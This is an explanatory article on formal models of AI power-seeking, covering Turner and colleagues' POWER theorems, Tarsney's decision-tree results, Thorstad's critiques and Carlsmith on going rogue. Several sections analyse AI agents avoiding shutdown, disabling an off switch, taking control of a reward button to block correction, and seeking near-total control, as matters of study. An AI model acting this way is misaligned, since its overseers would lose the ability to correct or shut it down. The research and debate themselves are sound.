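# Absolute and relative power in formal accounts of AI power-seeking

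## An agent's own power and its power compared with others'

In AI safety research, power-seeking is the tendency of an AI system to gather resources and keep its options open because these help with almost any goal. The idea rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as power, are useful for most final goals. Researchers have proved parts of the thesis for simplified decision problems. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) summarises one such result: under certain structural conditions, the best behaviour for an agent tends, across goals, to increase its power, defined as attainable future value and the preservation of options.

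Arguments about AI risk usually need the further claim that the system will leave people with less power than they had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains power-seeking as a preference for open options, expressly not as a wish to dominate humans, and then adds that empowering AI "might come at the cost of disempowering humans". A claim about one agent's prospects does not by itself establish a claim about everyone else's, and the link between them can fail. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* sketches a case in which an AI system with a credible route to operating away from Earth might find cooperation with people the fastest way to grow, at least in the early stages. This has been argued but not proved, and people may still lose something, because they have less leverage over a system that no longer depends on human infrastructure. Whether this counts as a loss of human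 power depends on what one measures.

### Absolute and relative measures

Suppose a firm and its only rival each make 100 units a year, and that output is a rough measure of power. The firm then tries to get ahead of its rival.

| What happens | Firm's output | Rival's output | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The firm finds new customers | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| The firm expands and its cheap parts help the rival expand too | 200 | 150 | 57% |
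| The firm takes all the rival's customers | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| The firm wrecks half the rival's plant and makes no more itself | 100 | 50 | 67% |

An absolute measure of power depends only on what one agent can achieve, which here is the firm's own output. A relative measure compares the firm with others, as a share, a ratio or a difference. Neither measure is enough to distinguish these cases, since the firm's output doubles whether the rival is unharmed, richer or bankrupt, and its share rises to 67% whether it finds new customers or wrecks a rival plant.

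Here, growth means a gain in one agent's power that leaves no other agent with less. Seizure means a gain obtained by lowering another's power, as when the firm takes the rival's customers. Blocking means lowering another's power without raising one's own, as in the example of the wrecked plant. An agent that wants a larger share of power always has some reason to block others, whereas an agent that wants only to be able to do more has such a reason only if others hinder it. Much of the argument about AI depends on how often they do.

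Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses "absolute power" to mean the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. "Total control" is a less confusing name for this, because an absolute measure of power also applies to an agent with hardly any power.

### Decision processes

Formal work replaces the firm with an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, and describes its situation as a state. For the firm, a state would cover its plant, cash and order book at one moment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. Two owners can face identical states but have different reward functions if one wants profit and the other wants fame.

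The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. In symbols, the value of policy π from state s is

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ],

where s₀ is the starting state s, the later states follow from using π, R is the reward function and E is the average over chance. A steady reward of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Now let the firm give up one period's reward to build a bigger plant, and earn 2 in every period after that. Building is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.4, building yields about 1.33 and carrying on as before about 1.67. The break-even point is γ = 0.5. Even with nobody else around, then, whether it pays to acquire capacity depends on the agent's patience as well as its goal.

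A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The formal quantity POWER is the value an agent can attain from a state, averaged over a distribution of goals.

A Markov decision process has one agent. Other people can appear only as part of the environment, with their behavior built into the transition probabilities, and they have no reward functions of their own. A theorem about the agent's value therefore cannot by itself show that other people's prospects get worse or better, because no quantity in the model represents those prospects.

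### Games, and why a fixed stock of land is not enough

A game supplies the missing quantities because it has two or more agents, called players, and a payoff for each. A player's best response is a policy that gives it the highest payoff available, given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria. For example, if two manufacturers earn money only when their plugs fit each other's sockets, there is one equilibrium in which both make round plugs and another in which both make square ones.

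Games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome; in a zero-sum game, that total is zero. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, as the two manufacturers would if they split the proceeds equally. General-sum games have no restriction on payoffs, and most mix conflict with shared interest.

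Matching pennies is a standard example of a constant-sum game. Alice and Bob each call heads or tails. Alice scores 1 if the calls match and Bob scores 1 if they differ, so the total is always 1. In the only equilibrium, both players call heads or tails with equal probability.

A contest over a fixed stock of something need not be constant-sum, as the essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* explains. Payoffs in game theory are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, not amounts of money, land or office. Theft, for example, only moves property from one person to another, but the thief's gain in utility need not equal the victim's loss.

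Suppose two neighbours dispute 100 hectares, and each values land at the square root of the area held, so each extra hectare adds less value than the last. If they fight for all of it at even odds, each can expect ½ × √100 = 5. If they divide it equally, each gets √50, about 7.1. The total is 100 hectares either way, yet both prefer the division, which could not happen in a constant-sum game. If one neighbour wants the hill for a telescope and the other wants the valley for wheat, they hardly compete.

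The opposite mistake is also possible. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, points to goods whose value lies in having more than someone else, such as status or what Thomas Hobbes called glory. Two owners who each care only about running the larger firm are in a constant-sum game, however fast the market grows.

Strictly speaking, even "constant-sum" is the wrong test because, as *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out, utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of Alice's scores in matching pennies by 100 doesn't change her choices, but the total becomes 100 when the calls match and 1 when they differ. After any such rescaling, it is still true that no outcome is a Pareto improvement on another (better for someone and worse for nobody). The essay proposes calling games with this property "completely adversarial".

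With three or more players, a constant total implies even less. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two payoffs, even if the original two players agree about everything. So a constant total across humans, companies and AI systems would not show that any particular two of them are opponents.

### Is power zero-sum by definition?

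All this concerns payoffs, and one might still insist that power differs from other goods in that one party's gain is another's loss. Political theorists have long argued about this. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, a later version of his conference paper, traces both positions back to Hobbes. In *Elements of Law* Hobbes defines power relatively, as "the excess of the power of one above that of another". In *Leviathan* he defines it absolutely, as a person's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", with no mention of anyone else. Read does not think this was carelessness. On his reading, the *Leviathan* definition leaves open whether power must come at another's expense, and Hobbes's account of life without enforceable law then explains why it does in those conditions.

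Some theorists of international relations use the relative definition. Robert Gilpin wrote that "power is always relative", so when two states both grow richer, the politically important effect is the one on their relative positions. In John Mearsheimer's theory, states maximise their share of world power.

A related distinction is between "power to", the capacity to act or bring something about, and "power over", which is getting other people to do what one wants. In Robert Dahl's version, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a disagreement over how the two relate. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power over as one kind of capacity, the capacity to impose one's will, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are different concepts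 and that it is a mistake to give a single account of both.

The distinction is not the same as the one between absolute and relative measures, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, the number of people who would obey an order is an absolute measure of power over. Power over also has no fixed total. Read cites the political scientist David Baldwin, who observed that A's ability to get B to do something can rise at the same time as B's ability to get A to do it. This can happen when two firms come to depend on each other's parts.

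In the 1950s, American sociologists debated whether power is zero-sum. C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that power in the United States was concentrating in a small, privileged and irresponsible group. Parsons's review of the book, *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957), disputed both Mills's facts and his concept of power. In passages that Read quotes, Parsons attributed to Mills a "zero-sum" notion of power, in which those who hold power get what they want by preventing others from getting what they want. Parsons compared power with wealth, which a society has to produce before anyone can divide it. He later extended the comparison to banking. He argued that citizens who trust a government and accept new obligations enable it to do things that nobody could do before, as in the New Deal, much as depositors who trust a bank enable it to create credit. When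 trust collapses, as he thought it had under McCarthyism, the total amount of power shrinks, much as credit does in a run on the banks.

Parsons's picture covers the power of the whole system but leaves out who ends up with it. Read considers this a serious gap, like that of an economist who could track GDP but had nothing to say about median household income. His example is Michael Mann's speculative history of the first states, in which collective power grew enormously while most individuals were trapped. *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) judged Parsons's treatment at least as partisan as the view he wanted to replace. Parsons could also be right about the concept of power while Mills was right about America, since power can grow in total and still pass into fewer hands.

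Peter Morriss, whom Read also discusses, holds that power itself is "never constant-sum", but that in some circumstances one person can gain it only if another loses it. A position close to this seems sensible, though Read finds it too quick because Morriss almost leaves power over others out of his account. It rightly requires anyone who claims that one agent's gain is another's loss to show that the circumstances make it so. On Gilpin's definition, every gain in power is a loss for others, and no theorem is needed to show it. But a theorem about an agent's attainable value concerns capacity, and reading its conclusion in Gilpin's sense changes the meaning of "power" halfway through the argument.

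### Four questions

Baldwin proposed making vague claims about national power precise by specifying who has power over whom, to do what, in what situation, by what means and for what purposes. Four questions can similarly clarify claims about power in formal models.

Whether a gain in power counts as growth or seizure depends on whose power is counted. According to Read, Machiavelli thought that the Senate and people of Rome could gain power together, but only by conquering someone else. That gain is growth if only the Senate and people are counted, but seizure if the conquered are included. Counting the power of "humanity" as a whole is risky for the same reason, because the total can rise while most people lose power.

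Whether an agent has lost power can depend on which goals are used to measure it. When wheat fills the valley, the neighbour with the telescope loses nothing that matters to her, but she can no longer build a house there. Her power has fallen when measured over many possible goals, though not when measured over her actual goal.

An account of an agent's power needs an assumption about how others behave, because the agent's prospects differ according to whether they carry on as before, respond as well as they can, or actively help. If the agent would lose a capacity once others reacted, assuming that they carry on as before overstates its power.

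Disempowerment is a fall in an agent's power compared with some baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether the agent counts as having lost or gained power. A commenter on *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* gives the example of two people arm-wrestling for a candy bar. The contest is zero-sum compared with having to share the bar, positive-sum compared with having no bar, and negative-sum compared with having a bar each. Similarly, a rival firm whose output falls from 100 to 90 has lost 10 compared with last year. But if its output would have fallen to 70 without the other firm's cheap parts, it has gained 20 compared with that outcome.

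The questions can change how one classifies a familiar example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) as a case of AI systems keeping their options open. Agents played hide-and-seek, scored only for hiding or finding, and the hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers. If we measure power over the goal of staying hidden, and take loose blocks as the baseline, the hiders gained power by lowering the seekers' power to find them, which makes this a case of seizure. The size of this gain depended on the seekers' behaviour, because the seekers later learned to get past the barriers with ramps.

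## The single-agent POWER theorems

The best-known theorems on AI power-seeking are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep a range of options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. The theorems concern a single agent and its own prospects.

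### Average attainable value

Turner and colleagues start from a common philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s), which is the value of the best policy for a reward function R from state s, measures how well the agent can achieve the goal that R represents. POWER averages this over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

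where E is the average over reward functions and γ is the discount factor.

For each reward function, the agent uses whichever policy is best for that function. POWER therefore measures how well the agent could do with a separate policy for each goal, not how well a single policy would serve them all. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per period. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too. Without this factor, the result would usually grow indefinitely as γ approached 1.

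Suppose the agent must choose among n absorbing states, meaning states it can never leave, and each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The agent goes to the best state and stays there, so V*(s) − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times the largest of the n draws. The factor in front cancels the γ/(1 − γ), and POWER is just the expected value of the largest draw. The chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so this expected value is

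∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

One option gives POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4. Returns diminish quickly, with the second option adding about 0.17 and the tenth less than 0.01.

These figures depend on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution puts all its weight on a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

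The theorems also depend on the agent's competence, because POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Some policy has a person choosing a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues therefore define a version that uses the policy the agent would actually come up with. In their example, which has five absorbing states, uniformly distributed rewards and no discounting, an agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random has POWER of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense just by learning, without anyone else losing any.

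An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore call power-seeking "relative", but they compare two actions of one agent, not the agent with anyone else.

### The permutation argument

POWER depends on the distribution of goals, so a state with more options need not have more POWER under every distribution. Turner and colleagues instead prove a claim about most distributions by permuting rewards among states.

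*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player can go left into a ghost and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so the player does best to die. These numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the fruits gets it in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same split, so twice as many of their assignments favour survival as favour death.

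Options are harder to count when each is a whole course of action. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never come back. The left room has two places, L1 and L2, and the right room has R1 and R2. The agent can stay indefinitely at L1, R1 or R2, but it must leave L2 after one step. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 at shutdown and 2/3 at R1. It is lower at L1 than at R1, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because if L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

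We can describe a course of action by how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. Its value is the sum over all states of these discounted visits times the state's reward. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay at L1" into "stay at R1", and "alternate between L1 and L2" into "alternate between R1 and R2". An agent at R1 can do both, so its options contain a copy of the options at L1. It can also move to R2 and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left.

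If a reward function gives L1 a higher optimal value than R1, swapping its rewards in the same way gives R1 the higher value. After the swap, the agent can earn from R1 whatever it could previously earn from L1, because the options at R1 include the copy of those at L1. From L1, it can now earn at most what it could previously earn from R1. For example, if L1 and L2 each carry a reward of 1 and every other state carries 0, L1 is worth 1/(1 − γ) and R1 is worth 0. The swap reverses these values.

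The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because a second swap would recover the originals. Each reward function that favours L1 therefore has its own partner that favours R1, so at least as many functions favour R1 as favour L1. The same pairing works for distributions of reward functions, so if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. A similar result holds for actions. If going right offers a copy of everything going left offers, and the agent has no other way into either region, going right tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal.

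"Most" has a technical meaning here. A reward function's orbit is the set of all its rearrangements. The theorem about actions implies that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the larger set of options as the smaller. An exact tie would satisfy this, but if the larger set includes an extra course of action that is uniquely best for some reward function, more members favour the larger set than the smaller in at least one orbit.

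Every rearrangement of a reward function counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real reward functions are not drawn at random from an orbit. They worry that designers may find it hard to pick out the members of an orbit that do not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

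Exact copies are hard to find in complicated environments. But a further theorem, which covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward, requires comparing only the places where an agent can end up. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so if the agent could instead settle in some other state, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, a living player can reach thousands of lasting outcomes, while a dead player has only one.

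An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not by definition more likely to be optimal, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. In a small environment with uniformly distributed rewards, going north leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with POWER of 2/3, but going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The northern state has an extra lasting option, but going there is a detour for an agent that has no use for that option.

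### Beyond optimal policies

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli based the argument on a weaker assumption, retargetability. A decision procedure has a setting, which might be a utility function, the reward function used in training or a number. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. The pairing argument then works without assuming optimality. If there are n such rearrangements, and they never turn two settings into the same one, each orbit has at least n times as many settings that favour survival as favour death.

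Even some crude procedures qualify. One picks at random among death, the cherry and the apple, and another takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death at every setting does not qualify.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. If a better algorithm can reach a sword three rooms away but stays in the first room because the key there has a higher reward, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful method should be able to train agents for many tasks. This prediction is plausible but is not part of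 the theorem.

### An agent and its neighbour

An example using the formula n/(n + 1) shows what the theorems leave out. Suppose an agent and its neighbour can each settle permanently on one of two plots of land, and the value of each plot is an independent uniform draw. With n = 2, each has POWER of 2/3.

| What happens | Agent's options | Neighbour's options | Agent's POWER | Neighbour's POWER |
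|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Growth: the agent clears a new plot | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Seizure: the agent takes one of the neighbour's plots | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blocking: the agent ruins one of the neighbour's plots | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

The agent's POWER rises to 0.75 whether it clears a new plot or takes one from the neighbour, so nobody could tell from that number alone which it did. Ruining a plot leaves the agent's POWER unchanged, so an agent that wants more POWER has no reason to do it.

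To fill in the neighbour's column, we would have to treat her as a second agent with options and possible goals of her own. The theorems include no second agent. In a Markov decision process, she is only part of the environment, like the weather.

Her behaviour can still affect the agent's POWER, so whether fencing her in seeks more POWER depends on what we assume she will do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she will take one of the agent's plots unless the agent fences her in. Leaving her alone then gives the agent an average POWER of 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2, or about 0.617, whereas fencing her in keeps it at about 0.667 and so seeks more POWER. If we change only that assumption, and give her a 30% chance of clearing a new plot for the agent instead, leaving her alone gives about 0.692, and fencing her in would lower the agent's POWER.

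The permutation argument can even count against harming her. Suppose the agent can build a permanent fence at any time, and some of its possible goals concern the fence. There are then four lasting outcomes, since the agent can settle on either plot with or without a fence. Waiting keeps all four open and gives POWER of 4/5, while building the fence now leaves only two and gives 2/3. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would reduce the available options. This gives the neighbour little protection, since two of the four outcomes include a fence and an agent that waits may well build it in the end.

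Turner and colleagues say they do not yet have a formal account of whether, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from other agents. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. That fits the case where the agent takes its neighbour's plot, but not the case where it clears a new one. So the conjecture needs a further premise, for example that useful resources are scarce and others already depend on them.

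Later work adds premises of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that power-seeking agents whose values are misaligned with human values would take power from humanity. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) reasons that most agent goals conflict with human goals, so an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. The theorems do not assume that goals conflict, and a model with one reward function cannot represent such a conflict. That requires a game with several players, which needs its own definition of POWER.

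### Selfless goals

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines whether power-seeking theorems support the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. He thinks the argument needs the strong premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He calls this premise Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

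The theorems establish much less, because having more POWER only means being better placed to achieve one's goals. Thorstad argues that until we know an agent's goals and what it would take to satisfy them, we cannot conclude that people will lose out. He writes that the theorems are even consistent with an agent seeking power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. That would not disempower people in any of the three senses that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes.

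Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, extends the point to selfless goals. The theorems are equally consistent with an agent seeking POWER to benefit humanity, to save the whales, or just to drink green tea.

The shutdown example is weaker than the others because it works if we measure POWER over the agent's actual goal, but not over a broad range of goals. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown has POWER of only 1/2, less than either room in the main example. The whale example avoids this problem because more options would help an agent save whales on almost any way of measuring POWER.

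The best reply accepts that example. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold across very different goals, so we should expect a whale-saver and a tyrant to both want more options. Turner and Tadepalli already granted in 2022 that their results are not concerning if the AI is aligned with human interests. They note that people would want a robotic mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation. The concern is agents whose goals are somewhat wrong, because they have the same reason to avoid shutdown as aligned agents do.

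Counting the overseers' options extends this reply. Suppose the overseers of a whale-saving agent can leave it running, retrain it or switch it off. With independent uniform rewards, the overseers' POWER is 0.75. If the agent disables the off switch, their POWER falls to 0.667, whether the agent's plans for the whales are good or bad. An agent with a selfless goal can therefore still reduce other people's power.

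This loss is far smaller than the disempowerment in Thorstad's premise, and it depends on how the agent avoids shutdown. An agent can also avoid shutdown by making itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off, and its overseers then still have all three options. So Thorstad is right that the theorems do not by themselves show that people would lose power, let alone catastrophically. But the reply does show that an agent's good intentions alone don't settle whether people would lose power.

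Thorstad also objects to counting permutations. In one of his examples, a man could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four numbers, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. But this is no evidence of how likely he is to commit a crime. Thorstad argues that, similarly, an intelligent agent with reasonable training doesn't need luck to avoid the many harmful rearrangements of its values.

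Another of his examples replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose the agent could otherwise settle in one of three states. A single shutdown state would be best in 25% of the rearrangements of four different rewards. If a Dreamland of nine states replaced it, there would be twelve rewards to rearrange, and the best state would be in Dreamland in 75% of the rearrangements.

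Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make AI systems retire. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they give up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. A defender could say that the real alternatives to shutdown differ in ways that matter to many goals, while varieties of sheep-counting do not. This seems true, but it relies on an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, and the permutation argument was meant to work without one.

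### Reward and the goals of trained agents

So far, a reward function has stood for an agent's goal. Turner came to think that this is usually wrong for trained agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, reward is not, in general, what the trained agent tries to obtain. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the agent's network, so that the agent becomes more likely to act in ways that led to reward in the past.

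In his example, a human presses a button to reward an agent for putting trash in a trash can. The agent is probably thinking about trash at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and put it away. If the agent later learns that the button produces reward, it has no obvious motive to press the button itself, because training has never reinforced thoughts about getting reward. It might even avoid doing so, because pressing the button could make the agent stop caring about trash.

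Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find an optimal policy, but their conditions do not hold in practice. Turner gives the example of value iteration, a method that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a large enough reward, this method would eventually send the agent there to take it. Real agents do not try every action, so they need not end up pursuing every large reward. Selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that optimise for reward either, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that optimise for it.

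Turner concludes that any reasoning based on the premise that agents optimise reward is "suspect until otherwise supported". He allows that an agent could come to care about reward, but expects this to be a secondary motive. In a note added in 2023, he says that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which are training algorithms that adjust the agent's behaviour directly without learning a model of the environment.

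None of this affects the mathematics of the POWER theorems, but it makes them harder to apply. A developer might train an agent on a reward function for which keeping options open is optimal, and get an agent that neither follows the optimal policy nor has that function as its goal. One could take R to be whatever goal the agent ends up with, but then one needs some reason to think that training spreads goals across an orbit. Or one could treat the reward function as a setting of the training process, as Turner and Tadepalli do, but then one needs evidence that changing the rewards would redirect trained agents towards outcomes that require power. Turner and Tadepalli think it would, because they expect different rewards to give agents different internal goals, but they label this as speculation.

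Turner has reservations about the step from reward to goals, but he still accepts that many goals call for the same means. In the same essay, he uses instrumental convergence to argue that agents with most goals would avoid becoming agents that care only about reward. He quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who says that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop others from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. If the AI took the button, the person who used to press it would lose a way of correcting the AI.

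## Tarsney's decision trees and the pizza example

The POWER theorems assume that the agent's goal is to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops this assumption. Tarsney assumes instead that the agent maximises expected utility, so it chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. He does not claim that every capable agent must do this, and doubts the usual arguments that it must. He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches at each choice or chance event and ends in outcomes.

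Suppose a vacant plot in a town will become a park, a school or a car park, and an official may have some say in the choice. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, such as 50% for the park and 25% for each of the others. Each strategy open to the official leads to a lottery, and Tarsney uses an absolute measure of power, the set of lotteries the official can reach. An official with no say can reach only one lottery, while an official with total control can reach all of them, because she can choose any use for the plot with certainty or choose at random, with whatever probabilities she likes.

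### Larger sets of lotteries

To predict what an agent with unknown goals will do, Tarsney imagines drawing its utility function at random. He allows any distribution in which swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, no region of possible utility functions is excluded, and the agent is almost sure to prefer some outcomes to others. An agent with equally good options picks one at random. Tarsney then defines four ways in which one position, A, can give more power than another, B, and works out what this agent would choose.

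| Ordering | A gives more power than B when | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside A's set, away from its edges | Almost surely chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
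| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside A's set, away from its edges, once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A than B |

For inclusion, suppose an agent must choose between two posts. In post B, the chances stay at 50% park, 25% school and 25% car park. In post A, the agent can accept those chances or raise the park's to 75% and split the rest equally between the other two. Agents who like the park more than the average of the other two choose A. The rest are indifferent, and about half of them choose A. The general proof has the same structure. A larger set can never be worse, and for any lottery outside the smaller set, some utility functions rank it above everything inside. The distribution gives those functions a positive probability, so an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

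Interiority is more demanding. If post B gives its holder a fixed one-third chance of each use, and post A starts with the same chances but lets its holder move ten percentage points from any use to any other, then anyone who prefers one use to another can do better in A. For example, an agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three uses has an expected utility of 0.5 in B and can reach 0.6 in A. To get A, it would accept a chance of up to one in six of ending up with its least favourite use instead.

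Relabelling outcomes allows more comparisons. It seems odd to say that an official who can choose between the park and the school has more or less power than one who can choose between the school and the car park, and relabelling makes them equal. But with relabelling, a random agent is not always more likely to choose the larger set. In Tarsney's counterexample, B offers one lottery over three outcomes, with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into one of A's, so A counts as the larger set. But the agent will choose B if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and A if it prefers the second to the first. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to choose A or B.

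Permuted interiority restores the stronger result. A random agent is equally likely to prefer B to its relabelled copy or the copy to B. But some agents only just prefer B to the copy, and because the copy lies in the interior of A's set, those agents like something in A better than either. They make a random agent more likely to prefer A to B than B to A. The result is still only a tendency, because an agent that strongly wants a park and has a fixed 80% chance of getting it would not swap that chance for wide powers over the school.

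Tarsney considers the philosopher Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. He accepts that his first two results are elementary, but he thinks they support more specific claims. A dead agent has only one lottery available. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive gives it at least as much power in the sense of inclusion, and normally more. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

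### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no score can rank every position by power and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we assume more about the agent's goals.

His proof compares two kinds of influence, which we can call a veto and a lobby. With three possible uses for the plot, a veto lets an official rule out one, leaving the others with a 50% chance each. A lobby lets her raise one to 60%, leaving the others with 20% each. An easy-to-please official values the car park at 0 and the other two uses at 1. The veto gives her an expected utility of 1 and the lobby gives her 0.8. A hard-to-please official values the park at 1 and the other two uses at 0. The veto gives her 0.5 and the lobby gives her 0.6.

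A distribution that treats the three uses symmetrically can produce nearly all easy-to-please officials, who will nearly all choose the veto, or nearly all hard-to-please officials, who will nearly all choose the lobby. So a score that ranks either option higher gives the wrong prediction for some distributions. For example, Tarsney considers a score that averages the highest probability the official can give to each possible set of outcomes. The veto scores about 0.69 and the lobby about 0.65, yet hard-to-please officials still choose the lobby. POWER ranks every state, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals.

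### Near-total control and the incentive to seek it

Tarsney thinks this problem matters less for an agent that could gain total control. An agent with total control can choose any lottery, so total control is at least as good as any other position for every expected-utility maximiser, whether easy or hard to please. No agent will ever literally have total control, but small changes in the set of available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is therefore nearly as attractive as total control.

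This does not mean that every such agent will try to get it. Tarsney allows that an agent may hold back if its prospects are already very good without more power, or if seeking power has serious drawbacks. He also expects his results to be of little use for prediction in a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot come close to total control, and where trying for it is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. Knowing that a prize is tempting is not enough to predict whether an agent will go after it. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

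In the second essay of his series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith breaks this decision into parts. He considers AI systems that make plans, care about outcomes, and look far enough ahead to gain power and use it. Going rogue means seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended. Whether going rogue is rational for such a system depends on how satisfied it is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how likely success is.

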